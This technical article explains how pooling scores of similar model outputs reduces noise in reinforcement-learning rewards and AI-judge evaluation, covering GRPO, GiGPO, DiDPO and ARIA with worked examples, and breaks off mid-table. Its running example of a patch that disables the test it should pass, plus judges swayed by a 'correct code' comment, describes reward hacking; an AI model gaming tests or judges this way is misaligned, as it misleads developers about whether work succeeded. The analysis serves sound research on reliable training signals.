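# Pooling Similar Model Outputs to Reduce Noise in Training and Evaluation

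## Three kinds of error, and which of them averaging removes

In AI training and testing, pooling means treating several similar outputs, answers or judgements as repeated measurements of one thing, and replacing them with their average or the result of a vote. Developers pool because the scores used to train and rank models contain errors, and an average of several scores is usually closer to the truth than a single score. How much closer depends on the kind of error, because some errors shrink as more scores are averaged and others don't.

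Suppose a developer gives a coding model the same bug report eight times and gets eight patches. All eight fix the faulty line in the same way, differing only in variable names, comments and the order of two statements that do not affect each other. A second model, acting as judge, reads each patch once and grades it from 0 to 10. The grades are 7, 4, 8, 6, 7, 3, 8 and 5, which average 6. Since the patches do the same thing, the five-point gap between the best and worst grades is due to the judge's error. The average may also be wrong, but the developer couldn't tell that from the eight grades.

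These grades are hypothetical, but real judges behave this way. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems and altered them without changing what the programs did. GPT-4o, acting as judge, recognised 63.1% of the incorrect Python programs as incorrect. Replacing the variable names with random letters lowered that figure to 55.4%, and adding a comment reading "correct code" lowered it to 51.0%. The judges in that experiment date from 2024 and early 2025.

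### Where the scores come from

An output is one complete response or sequence of actions that a model produces. Reinforcement learning researchers call it a rollout. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own rollouts. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and training makes rollouts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. Outside training, this kind of number is called a score.

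For mathematics and code, a program can often score a response by checking it against the known solution or running tests. For other tasks, developers use a reward model or an AI judge. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers build one by asking people to compare several responses to the same prompt, then training the network on those preferences (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). An AI judge is a general language model with written instructions to grade a response or pick the better of two.

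A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. A judge usually generates its verdict by sampling words, so it may grade a patch 7 now and 5 a minute later. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose between the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan had picked responses of nearly equal quality, and verdicts would vary less if one response were good and the other bad.

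### What a score is made of

One can write the grade that patch i receives at its t-th reading as a sum of four parts:

score = true quality + shared error + output-specific error + scoring noise

x(i,t) = q(i) + b + d(i) + e(i,t)

Scoring noise, e, changes each time the judge reads the same patch. Output-specific error, d, stays the same across readings of the same patch but varies from patch to patch. For example, the judge might mark down the sixth patch every time because it uses ugly variable names. Shared error, b, is common to all eight patches. If every patch opens with a comment confidently claiming a thorough fix, the judge may score the whole set too generously.

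Scoring one patch many times and averaging the scores drives e towards zero but doesn't change d or b. Averaging over the eight patches also shrinks e and leaves b unchanged, but it shrinks d too, because the judge's quirks raise some patches' scores and lower others'.

The literature often uses a coarser split. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on predicted experimental results because running every experiment would take too many resources. It treats the predicted score as the real score plus a bias plus zero-mean noise, and defines the bias as whatever remains after averaging for a given rollout. This bias combines b and d. Separating them matters only when pooling over different texts, because only then does averaging affect them differently.

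With a fixed reward model, pooling over different texts is the only kind of averaging that helps. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several reward models the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has many equally correct answers. One model, Skywork V1, scored Novak Djokovic at -1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at -19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored -18.8, higher than Farah. Scoring the same answers again would return the same numbers. As Viswanathan and colleagues point out, the apparent noise in such a model is a fixed function of the text, and one can treat it as random only across different responses.

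They also tried to create variation artificially. Dropout switches off a few of a network's connections at random, so each pass gives a slightly different score, and they averaged four such passes per response. For the four reward models in that test, the averaged scores were no more alike across equally good answers than the single scores were. Averaging removed the noise that dropout had added but did not change the model's underlying rating of Robert Farah.

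Whether an error is shared or output-specific depends on which outputs are pooled. For example, a judge may score a patch too high because it contains the comment "correct code". If only one of eight patches has the comment, the error is output-specific, and averaging with the other seven dilutes it. If all eight have it, the error is shared, and averaging doesn't remove it. This limits pooling, because the similarity that lets outputs count as measurements of one thing also makes the judge likely to make the same mistakes on them.

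Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the variance of a set of scores by source. Averaging reduces the error from a source only when that source varies among the averaged scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the method to 350,000 judgements of AI systems. When a judge favors one system over another, the resulting error falls as judges are added, but adding test questions does not reduce it. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, reliability with a single current judge grading on a 0–5 scale therefore cannot exceed 0.798 (where 1 is perfect), even with unlimited questions. The service that relayed calls to the judges stored earlier replies, and 99.8% of the repeat calls initially returned an identical stored copy. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have appeared to have no scoring noise at all.

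Shared error is hard to notice because ratings that contain it can still be reliable and agree with human ratings. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated ratings of short written requests, in which every AI rater is built to favor longer responses. The average over four prompts and three models reached a reliability of 0.93 and agreed with the simulated human raters at least as well as those raters agreed with one another. It still overrated long responses, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The error appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between AI and human scores with the length of the responses.

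Output-specific error can go undetected in the same way. When one judge scores responses using one prompt, no statistic computed from those scores can separate the judge's errors from real differences between the responses, according to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026). In the example, the grade of 3 may mean that the judge underrates the sixth patch or that the patch is worse. Determining which requires knowledge from outside the scores, in this case that all eight patches behave alike.

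### How much an average gains

Suppose there are n scores, that each has an error with variance s² (its average squared size, if the errors centre on zero), and that any two of the errors have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to s², and n(n - 1) covariances, each equal to r s². So

variance of the average = [n s² + n(n - 1) r s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 - r)/n)

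If n scores each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is s²(r + (1 - r)/n). This equals s²/n when r = 0 and s² when r = 1, in which case extra scores don't reduce the variance. For values of r in between, the variance falls toward rs² as n grows.

A convenient way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would do as well. Setting s²/m equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

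effective sample size = n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

For n = 8 and r = 0.3 the result is 8/3.1, or about 2.6. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses the same figures for votes, where eight attempts at a mathematics problem whose errors correlate at 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. Sixteen attempts are equivalent to 2.9 and a hundred to 3.3, which is also the limit, since the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

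The correlation r between the errors of two grades is the variance of the error they have in common divided by the total error variance of a single grade. Suppose that across many bugs of this sort the shared error has a variance of 1.5, the output-specific error 2.5 and the scoring noise 1.0, for a total of 5. Grades of two different patches for one bug have only the shared error in common, so r is 1.5/5, or 0.3. Two grades of the same patch also have the output-specific error in common, so r rises to 4/5, or 0.8.

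| What the judge scores | Judge calls | Error variance of the average | Typical error, in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, once | 1 | 1.5 + 2.5 + 1.0 = 5.0 | 2.2 | 1 |
| One patch, eight times | 8 | 1.5 + 2.5 + 1.0/8 = 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Eight patches, once each | 8 | 1.5 + 2.5/8 + 1.0/8 = 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Eight patches, eight times each | 64 | 1.5 + 2.5/8 + 1.0/64 = 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

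With eight calls, having the judge score eight patches once each helps about twice as much as having it score one patch eight times. The other 56 calls in the bottom row add almost no benefit. The advice would reverse for a judge with a lot of scoring noise and few fixed quirks. For a reward model with no scoring noise, the second row would be identical to the first.

The spread of the eight grades understates the error in their average, because the shared error moves all eight grades together and adds nothing to the spread. Their variance is about 3.4, close to the 3.5 that output-specific error and scoring noise should produce together. The textbook standard error, the square root of 3.4/8, is 0.65 points. The real figure is 1.4, and the difference can't be detected from these eight grades alone.

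### Scores, answers and judgements

The formulas apply to anything that one can average, and in the case of AI models people pool three different things.

They pool the scores of similar outputs, as with the patches. Unlike the other uses of pooling, this requires the outputs to be about equally good. If the sixth patch really does break something, its score of 3 is a sound measurement, and raising it to the average of 6 discards that information.

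Majority voting pools answers and needs no judge. A model attempts a problem eight times, each attempt ends in a number, and the most frequent number becomes the final answer. The errors here are the model's own mistakes in solving the problem. The shared error is a mistake that the model makes on most attempts, and when the resulting wrong answer is more frequent than the right one, the vote selects it.

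They also pool judgements of a single output, by asking one judge repeatedly or by asking several. Because there is only one output, they don't need to consider whether different outputs are equally good. Repeated calls to the same judge remove scoring noise. A panel of different judges can also dilute one judge's consistent quirks, but only to the extent that the judges' errors differ. Anand found that judges from the same model family disagree less than judges from different families do.

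### The group average in GRPO is a baseline

One very common training method already averages over rollouts, and it is easy to mistake this for pooling. The method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and made it popular with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a year later. For each prompt, the model being trained produces a rollout group, say eight rollouts. A verifier, reward model or judge gives each a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward, and the difference is the rollout's advantage:

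A(i) = reward(i) - average reward of the group

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The update follows the group average of A(i) ∇log π(i), where π(i) is the probability the model gives to rollout i and ∇log π(i) is the direction to change the model's parameters to raise that probability. The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but several later versions do not.

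*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument for subtracting a number from each reward. Without the subtraction, if every rollout for a prompt earned between 90 and 100, the update would push strongly towards all of them and obscure which were better. The term ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own rollouts, so subtracting any number that does not depend on the rollout leaves the expected update unchanged. Choosing a number near the prompt's expected reward makes the update much less noisy. Older methods trained a second network to predict that expected reward, while GRPO estimates it from the group.

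The plain group average includes a rollout's own reward, which scales the expected update down by a factor of (G - 1)/G for a group of G. The leave-one-out version avoids this by comparing each rollout with the average of the others. The patch with a grade of 3 has an advantage of -3 against the full average of 6, and -3.4 against the other seven's average of 6.4.

For a group made up of the eight patches, the advantages are +1, -2, +2, 0, +1, -3, +2 and -1. All eight patches are equally good, so each advantage should be zero, and everything the model receives from this group is error. The subtraction removes only the error that all the grades share, and leaves almost all of the output-specific error and scoring noise. Zhou and colleagues prove that with large groups GRPO performs as well as a method that knows each prompt's true expected reward, but even that method would leave the sixth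 patch with its undeserved advantage of -3.

Pooling changes the rewards before they are compared. In the group of eight, it would give every patch a reward of 6 and so an advantage of zero. Suppose instead that the group holds sixteen rollouts, and that the other eight repair the bug differently and average 4. The group average is then 5. Without pooling, the near-identical patches get advantages from -2 to +3. With pooling, each gets +1. Pooling removes most of the quirks and the noise, but the shared error no longer cancels, because the other eight rollouts do not have it. If the judge overrates the near-identical patches by two points and grades the other eight correctly, the two repairs are equally good and the +1 is entirely due to the judge's error.

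### What training averages out unaided

A training run adds up contributions from many rollouts. Scoring noise is independent each time, so it lowers the sixth patch's score today but may raise the score of the same text tomorrow, and over many steps these errors cancel.

Much of this happens even within one step, as the eight patches show. The part of the update that concerns the repair is nearly the same for all of them, so its total depends on the sum of the eight grades. Pooling doesn't change that sum, because eight sixes make 48, just as the original grades do. It removes the rest of the update, which pushes the model towards the variable names in the patches graded 8 and away from those in the patch graded 3. If the difference in grades came from noise that varies from one grading to the next, later steps would have undone that push anyway, so with pooling the model learns the same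 thing in the long run from fewer rollouts. If the judge marks those names down every time, later steps without pooling repeat the push, and training may end up exploiting the judge's preference.

Under standard smoothness assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained model's score and the best attainable one is bounded by a sum of three terms. The first shrinks as training goes on. The second, for bias, doesn't depend on the number of training steps or the step size, so longer or more cautious training cannot lower it. The third, for noise, has the step size as a factor, so smaller steps reduce it. More rollouts also reduce the noise. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each prompt's contribution for pass-or-fail rewards with the leave-one-out baseline.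 It falls as 1/(n - 1), where n is the number of rollouts, so going from eight rollouts to fifteen halves it. Their derivation assumes that a rollout's reward is unrelated to the size of its gradient. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on machine-learning tasks, correcting only the bias improved their agents by 2.2 to 2.8 percentile points, and reducing only the noise improved them by 0.9 to 1.7.

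Fresh noise averages out when its mean is zero and it enters the update undistorted. Errors in pass-or-fail rewards break the first condition. A correct solution cannot score higher than a pass, so a random error can only lower its reward, while an error on a wrong solution can only raise it. If a verifier misjudges a random 10% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, the expected difference in reward between the two falls from 1 to 0.8. The direction of learning stays the same, but the signal is weaker. Many developers also penalize drift from the original model (the KL penalty), and the weakened reward counts for less against that penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that GRPO then settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with clean rewards, however long training lasts.

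Dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the other condition, because the noise changes the divisor. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted 10% of the test results in different patterns. With clean rewards, the model's final score was 0.884. Inverting every result in a random tenth of rollout groups gave 0.883. Inverting the results of single rollouts at the same rate gave 0.863, though that score comes from only two training runs. Each rollout has the same expected reward under both patterns. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, but the other 90% of groups still push the model in the correct direction. Inverting one rollout in a group where all eight are correct gives that rollout a large negative advantage, when all eight advantages should be zero.

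Pooling within the group also cannot remove whole-group inversion, since all eight rollouts share the error. Training still worked because Plesner and colleagues drew new inversions each time a prompt came up. They note that their controlled experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

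## Clustering similar outputs and giving each cluster one reward

The eight patches belong together because they all do the same thing. In a real training run, nobody has checked that they do, and one might contain an extra line that disables the test it was supposed to pass. A developer who wants to pool the patches must then decide from the text, test results and scores whether that patch belongs with the other seven.

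### How much difference in quality pooling can absorb

Suppose a cluster has n outputs whose true qualities have variance t², the quality spread, and each score has an independent error with variance s². For the patches, s² includes both output-specific error and scoring noise. Shared error shifts a single score and an average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

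If each output keeps its own score, the mean squared error is s². If every output gets the cluster average instead, the error has two parts. The output's quality differs from the average quality of the cluster, and the mean square of that difference is t²(1 - 1/n). The average also keeps some scoring error, with variance s²/n. So

error with its own score = s²

error with the cluster average = t²(1 - 1/n) + s²/n

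Pooling is better when the second line is smaller than the first. Subtracting s²/n from both lines leaves t²(1 - 1/n) < s²(1 - 1/n), and the common factor cancels. Full pooling therefore helps exactly when t² is below s², regardless of cluster size. A larger cluster only increases how much pooling helps or hurts.

If a judge has a typical error of two points (s = 2), scoring eight outputs separately gives a mean squared error of 4. Suppose the eight are pooled into one cluster. If their qualities typically differ from their mean by one point (t = 1), the error falls to 0.875 + 0.5 = 1.375, about a third of that. If they typically differ by three points (t = 3), it rises to 7.875 + 0.5 = 8.375, more than twice the error of separate scores.

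The condition concerns the average over a cluster, which can hide a large error on one output. In the earlier example, the output-specific error and scoring noise had a combined variance of 3.5. Suppose seven patches have a true quality of 6 and the eighth, which disables the test, has a quality of 0. The quality spread is then 4.5, so pooling raises the average squared error. It cuts the squared error on each of the seven good patches from 3.5 to 1.0, but raises it on the eighth from 3.5 to 28, because that patch's expected reward is now 5.25. With nineteen good patches and one bad one, the spread is only 1.8 and pooling lowers the average squared error, but the bad patch's expected reward rises to 5.7.

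A second limitation is that an accurate reward isn't always useful. With t = 1 and s = 2, the pooled rewards are closer to true quality than the separate scores are, but they are all equal, so they give no information about which of the eight outputs is best. The separate scores give some, since their correlation with true quality is 0.45, and over a long training run the model could eventually learn the small differences in quality from them. Pooling helps most when there are few rollouts and each wording appears only once.

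### Matching states, texts and partial results

The strictest rule is to group only what is identical. Whole responses are seldom identical, but agents that act over many steps in an environment often pass through identical states. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that uses these repeated states. GiGPO starts eight rollouts from the same task and initial state. It treats each distinct state they reach as an anchor state and collects all the actions taken from it. Each action's return is the reward that came later, discounted by 5% per step. Subtracting the anchor state's average return from each action's return gives a step-level advantage, which GiGPO adds to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole rollout.

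One example in the GiGPO paper comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one rollout, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks through to the next page and fails. All three clicks started from the same page, so GiGPO can rank them. The first item ranks highest, followed by the second item, which was discounted more because success came later, and then the next page.

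The three clicks keep different rewards, and the average serves only as a baseline, an estimate of how promising the results page was, so this is not pooling in the full sense. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GiGPO raised success on WebShop from 66.1% under GRPO to between 72.8% and 75.2%, depending on whether it divided by the standard deviation. On ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text form, success rose from 77.6% to about 90%. The extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration.

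Steps with the same current state can have different prompts, because an agent's prompt usually includes what it has done so far. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that this may bias comparisons between them. *A^2Agent* (2026), which trains agents to find the relevant code in a repository, reports that the same action occurs after 3.29 different histories on average, so it groups only turns with the same action history.

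Strict matching can leave many steps without a signal. When *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) required the history to match exactly, 33.7% of WebShop steps and 44.5% of ALFWorld steps got no signal, because they had no peer or because all their peers had the same return. Looser matching can group steps that have different goals or available actions. A similarity threshold also gives a state that barely passes the same weight as a nearly identical one, so *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) drops the threshold and weights every state by how many distinctive words it shares with the current one.

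Another approach compares outputs by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so outputs with similar lists can be grouped together. Some methods take the numbers from a reward model's hidden states, and others ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. Embeddings can recognise paraphrases, which exact matching cannot, but they may barely change when a short edit has large consequences.

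*DiDPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares pieces of code patches by combining embeddings with a count of shared tokens. Two pieces match if their similarity is at least 0.8 and they both add code or both delete it. The method gives higher scores to longer and more frequent pieces. A piece of average length L that occurs n times gets the score (1 - e^(-L))(1 - e^(-(n-1))). The method then compares each piece's return with the average return of the matching pieces, much as GiGPO does with states.

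On APPS, a collection of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 31.3%. Matching whole changes instead of pieces gave 25.0%, and using no such groups gave 23.8%. Wang and colleagues also used a 27-billion-parameter language model to group the pieces. That gave 21.5%, worse than no grouping, which they attributed to the model's tendency to form a few large groups and to occasional formatting failures.

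They bound the squared error of their advantage by two terms, one for mismatches within a group and one for noise divided by the group's size m. These closely resemble the two terms in the break-even formula, but the second understates the noise. Noise in the group's average falls as 1/m, but the advantage subtracts that average from the rollout's own return, which keeps all its noise. Only replacing the return with the average would remove that noise.

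The remaining approach ignores wording and groups outputs by how well they have scored so far. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Anything in Graphic Design*, trained a model that lists the elements of a poster one at a time, from back to front. After each element, a program can compute F1, a score that falls when the list misses elements or includes false ones. Ideally, the reward for an element would be the change it makes to the expected final F1. Measuring that directly requires generating many new completions after every element.

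Zhu and colleagues used the sixteen rollouts they had already sampled for each image, and at each position they clustered those with similar F1 so far. An element's reward is the change in F1 it caused minus the average change within its cluster. To check the idea, they stopped rollouts on 500 images at three positions and generated 20 new completions for each of 36,018 partial lists, about 720,000 in all. They used these completions to estimate how much F1 would still improve, and averages over just two clusters correlated at 0.81 with those estimates.

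In training, the method reached 79.7 on their test set against 74.2 for GRPO. A version that averaged over all rollouts at a given position reached 79.2, so very little of the gain came from the clusters. The correlation of 0.81 is compatible with this because it covers all images and positions together. Part of it probably reflects how hard an image is and how many elements remain, which an average without clusters also captures. Two rival methods that did generate new completions during training, nine at a time, reached only 58. Zhu and colleagues explain that nine completions are too few to measure small changes in a continuous score.

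None of these rules is safe for every patch. The table shows the results of applying them to three patches that a developer might compare with an honest repair. The first and third are as good as the repair and should be pooled with it, but the second should not.

| Rule for pooling | Same repair, new variable names | Same repair, plus a line that disables a test | Different repair, equally good |
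|---|---|---|---|
| Identical files | Kept apart | Kept apart | Kept apart |
| Identical test results | Pooled | Pooled, wrongly | Pooled |
| Nearby embeddings | Pooled | Probably pooled, wrongly | Probably kept apart |
| Equal score so far | Pooled | Pooled, if the score counts failed tests | Pooled |

Exact matching depends on what the developer records as the state. If the state is the full contents of the files, no two of the eight patches match. If it is the list of failed tests, the disabling patch matches the honest ones, since a test that doesn't run isn't listed as failed. Recording the number of tests that ran would separate them, and further tests on the members of a cluster can expose other hidden differences. Wang and colleagues' method would isolate the extra line, but if the line occurs in only one rollout, n - 1 is zero and so is its score. The line then joins no group, so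 only the reward for the whole rollout can penalize it.

### ARIA: one reward per intention

GiGPO, DiDPO and the poster method all use the cluster average as a baseline. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ARIA*, went further and gave every member of a cluster the same reward. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct learn four conversational games:

- In Twenty Questions, the model identifies one of 157 words by asking yes-or-no questions.
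- In Guess My City, it identifies one of 100 cities and may ask any kind of question.
- In Bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round.
- In Negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price.

The reward comes only at the end of a game. A player can word the same move, such as offering a concession to encourage one in return, in many ways, and most wordings occur only once. Each of those wordings gets its reward from a single game, so a good move in a lost game looks bad. ARIA handles this in five steps.

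1. The model plays 1,000 games. In Bargaining and Negotiation it plays against itself.
2. An embedding model converts every message, from either side, into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm starts with each message in a cluster of its own. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, which produces a tree that one can cut to get any number of clusters, k. Yang and colleagues call these clusters intentions. In Bargaining, the top of the tree separates offers from decisions, and lower branches separate opening offers from compromises.
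4. The method replaces each message with the number of its cluster, so that a game becomes a sequence of numbers. A move's return is the final reward, discounted for the moves still to come. All moves that belong to the same cluster and follow the same sequence of cluster numbers get the average of their returns.
5. Training then makes each move more likely in proportion to its pooled return, by maximizing the sum of log π(move | history) × pooled return. This is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It is offline here because it learns from the stored games.

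In the fourth step, two moves share a reward only if the entire conversations before them have the same sequence of cluster numbers. Five messages can form 32 sequences with two clusters and about a million with sixteen. The choice of k therefore affects both how many matches exist and how loose they are.

GRPO subtracts a baseline from the return, but the fifth step uses the pooled return itself as the advantage. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, the update never directly lowers a move's probability. A move becomes less likely only because moves with higher returns gain more.

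### What ARIA gained

Yang and colleagues compared ARIA with six other training methods. Four were offline, including imitation of successful games and two forms of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. Two were online, including one that used GRPO. In Bargaining and Negotiation, the trained models played against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures below are percentages of games won or solved.

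| Game | Before training | Best of the six other methods | ARIA, first round | ARIA, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 29.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Negotiation | 38.3 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Twenty Questions | 27.5 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Guess My City | 13.5 | 17.5 | 29.0 | 36.0 |

The paper reports an average gain of 9.95% over the other methods, close to its first-round lead of about 9.5 points over the average of the six. Its first-round leads over the best other method in each game were 3.0, 3.4, 0.5 and 11.5 points. Later rounds each added 1,000 new games, so the first round is the fairer comparison with the other offline methods. The half-point lead in Twenty Questions is well within the typical error of about three points for 200 test games. The lead in Guess My City is far too large to be chance.

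An ablation, which means removing parts of a method to see what each contributes, is better evidence for pooling itself. ARIA beat its reduced versions by 17.91% in Bargaining and 13.80% in Negotiation, although all versions finished training with similar losses. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to pooling and a smaller part to the discount.

The method also worked on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average over Bargaining and Negotiation rose from 36.7 to 56.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's average rose only from 9.1 to 10.2, and that model almost never won in Bargaining before or after. A model that rarely wins gets few rewards for averaging to spread over similar moves.

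The errors that ARIA averages away come from luck in the rest of the game, including what the opponent does next, rather than from a judge. The break-even condition suggests why pooling suits this case. If the moves in a cluster lead to a win half the time overall, the win-or-lose result has a variance of 0.25, which is the sum of t² and s². Pooling then gives more accurate rewards as long as t² is below 0.125, meaning that the moves' chances of winning have a standard deviation below 35 percentage points. Few rewordings of the same offer would change the odds that much. When a judge grades patches with a typical error of two points in ten, the real differences within a cluster must be much smaller for pooling to help.

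### Choosing the number of clusters

Yang and colleagues chose the number of clusters, k, for the Negotiation messages using three standard measures: the silhouette score, the Calinski–Harabasz index and the Davies–Bouldin index. The silhouette score compares a message's average distance to the rest of its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The combined score was highest at k = 2. All three measures favor clusters that are compact and far apart, and messages about a price are so similar that only the coarsest division stood out. The finer distinctions that matter for winning are only small distances in the embedding.

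They replaced these measures with one based on rewards. SplitScore(k) is the average absolute change in a move's pooled return when the number of clusters goes from k to k + 1:

SplitScore(k) = sum over all moves of |pooled return with k + 1 clusters - pooled return with k clusters| / number of moves

ARIA picks the smallest k for which the score stays below 0.01 at that k and at the next ten values. Each split usually affects fewer moves than the one before, so the score tends to fall as k grows.

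The win rates depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it to 0.1 gave four clusters in Bargaining and two in Negotiation, and the win rates fell to 43.9 and 38.0. Lowering it to 0.001 gave 100 clusters in each game and win rates of 46.6 and 35.8. Either change lowered the average win rate by more than eight points. With two clusters, the number that scored best on the standard measures, the model was no better at Negotiation than before training (38.3). Such coarse clusters may still have made individual rewards more accurate, but the rewards no longer distinguished good offers from bad ones.

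SplitScore does not distinguish real differences from noise. Splitting the eight equally good patches into the first four and the last four gives averages of 6.25 and 5.75, so every reward moves by 0.25 points, all of it error. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.025, more than twice ARIA's threshold.

Rare cases cause the opposite problem. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 patches contains 999 with a true quality of 0.6 and one that disables the test and has a quality of 0. Even with a perfect judge, splitting off the bad patch gives a SplitScore of only 0.0012. The split lowers the bad patch's reward from 0.6 to 0, but SplitScore averages the change over all 1,000 patches, so ARIA would leave the bad patch in the cluster.

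The silhouette score can help choose the number of clusters. Zhu and colleagues used it to do this at each position in their poster lists and got 79.7, compared with 79.3 when they fixed the number at four. They were clustering F1 values, so the distance between two outputs measured a difference in quality, whereas distance between sentence embeddings measures only a difference in meaning.

### What the theory guarantees

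Yang and colleagues support ARIA with proofs that pooling lowers variance and adds little bias. The first proof uses the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the rewards A into a part within clusters and a part between them. If C is the cluster,

Var(A) = average of Var(A | C) + Var(average of A in C)

Replacing each reward with its cluster's average removes the variance within clusters and keeps the variance between them. In the earlier group of sixteen, the eight near-identical patches averaged 6 and the other eight averaged 4, so the variance between clusters is 1. The grades of the near-identical patches have a variance of 3 around their average. If the other eight vary as much, the total variance is 3 + 1 = 4, and pooling reduces it to 1.

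This result holds for any clustering, good or bad, even if the judge made no errors and the patches differed in quality. Putting all sixteen patches into one cluster would reduce the variance to zero, but the model would learn nothing.

Training depends on the update, which is the reward multiplied by ∇log π (g for short). A second lemma states that pooling also lowers the variance of this product. Write each reward as the cluster average Ā plus a deviation δ. The mean square of the update without pooling exceeds the mean square with pooling by the average of

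g²δ² + 2g²Āδ

The proof keeps only the first term, which is never negative. It also treats the average update as the same with and without pooling. Both steps are valid if, within a cluster, δ is unrelated to which wording the model produced, since the wording determines g. The paper does not state this condition.

Pooling leaves the average update unchanged when reward differences within a cluster come from luck in the rest of a game or from fresh scoring noise. A judge's fixed quirks depend on particular wordings, so pooling them does change the average update. This is an improvement, because the model would otherwise learn the quirks. Pooling also changes the average update when the outputs differ in quality, but that makes the update worse.

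The lemma can fail badly, as a small example shows. Suppose a model writes an honest patch 90% of the time and a test-disabling one 10% of the time, the rewards are correctly 1 and 0, and the only parameter is the log-odds of the disabling patch. Then g is -0.1 for the honest patch and 0.9 for the disabling one. Without pooling, the update is -0.1 after an honest patch and 0 after a disabling one, so the disabling patch becomes rarer. With pooling, both patches get a reward of 0.9, and the updates are -0.09 and 0.81. These average zero, so the model learns nothing on average. The variance of the update also rises from 0.0009 to 0.0729, a factor of 81.

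Another theorem in the paper shows that the gap between the estimated update and its expected value shrinks as σ/√N, where σ² is the variance and N is the number of games. If pooling halves the variance, half as many games give the same precision. But this expected value is calculated with pooled rewards, so it includes any bias in those rewards.

To limit the bias, Yang and colleagues assume that all actions in a cluster have nearly equal consequences. Two actions are ε-bisimilar if their immediate rewards differ by at most ε, and so do their probabilities of leading to any set of next states. Their long-run values then differ by at most 2ε/(1 - γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the bias in the update is at most proportional to ε. The bound on the difference in values can be large in long tasks. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95, two actions in one cluster could differ in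 value by as much as 0.4, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

ARIA clusters messages by their embeddings, which does not guarantee that messages in the same cluster have similar consequences, as the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings may miss fine differences in behavior. In Bargaining, an offer to keep 60 dollars out of 100 and an offer to keep 40 may differ by a single character.

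## Smoothing rewards and merging scores that are nearly equal

Full pooling treats every difference between the scores in a cluster as error, and separate scoring treats every difference as real. If some of the difference is error and some is real, a developer can do better than either by moving each score only part of the way towards the average of similar outputs. This is partial pooling:

new reward = cluster average + w × (own score - cluster average)

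At w = 1 every output keeps its own score. At w = 0 every output gets the cluster average, as in ARIA.

### How far to move each score

Let t² again be the quality spread in a cluster of n outputs, and s² the variance of each score's independent error. Partial pooling leaves three errors in the new reward. The cluster average has a scoring error with variance s²/n. The output loses a fraction 1 - w of its real distance from the cluster's average quality, and it keeps a fraction w of the distance between its own scoring error and the average one. Together these give

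error with partial pooling = (1 - 1/n)[(1 - w)²t² + w²s²] + s²/n

Only the bracket depends on w. Its slope is 2ws² - 2(1 - w)t², which is zero when

w = t²/(t² + s²)

The best weight is the share of the cluster's variance that comes from real differences in quality. Like the break-even condition for full pooling, it doesn't depend on cluster size. The table gives the mean squared errors for eight outputs and a judge with a typical error of two points.

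| Typical difference in quality (t) | Best w | Separate scores | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 2.3 |
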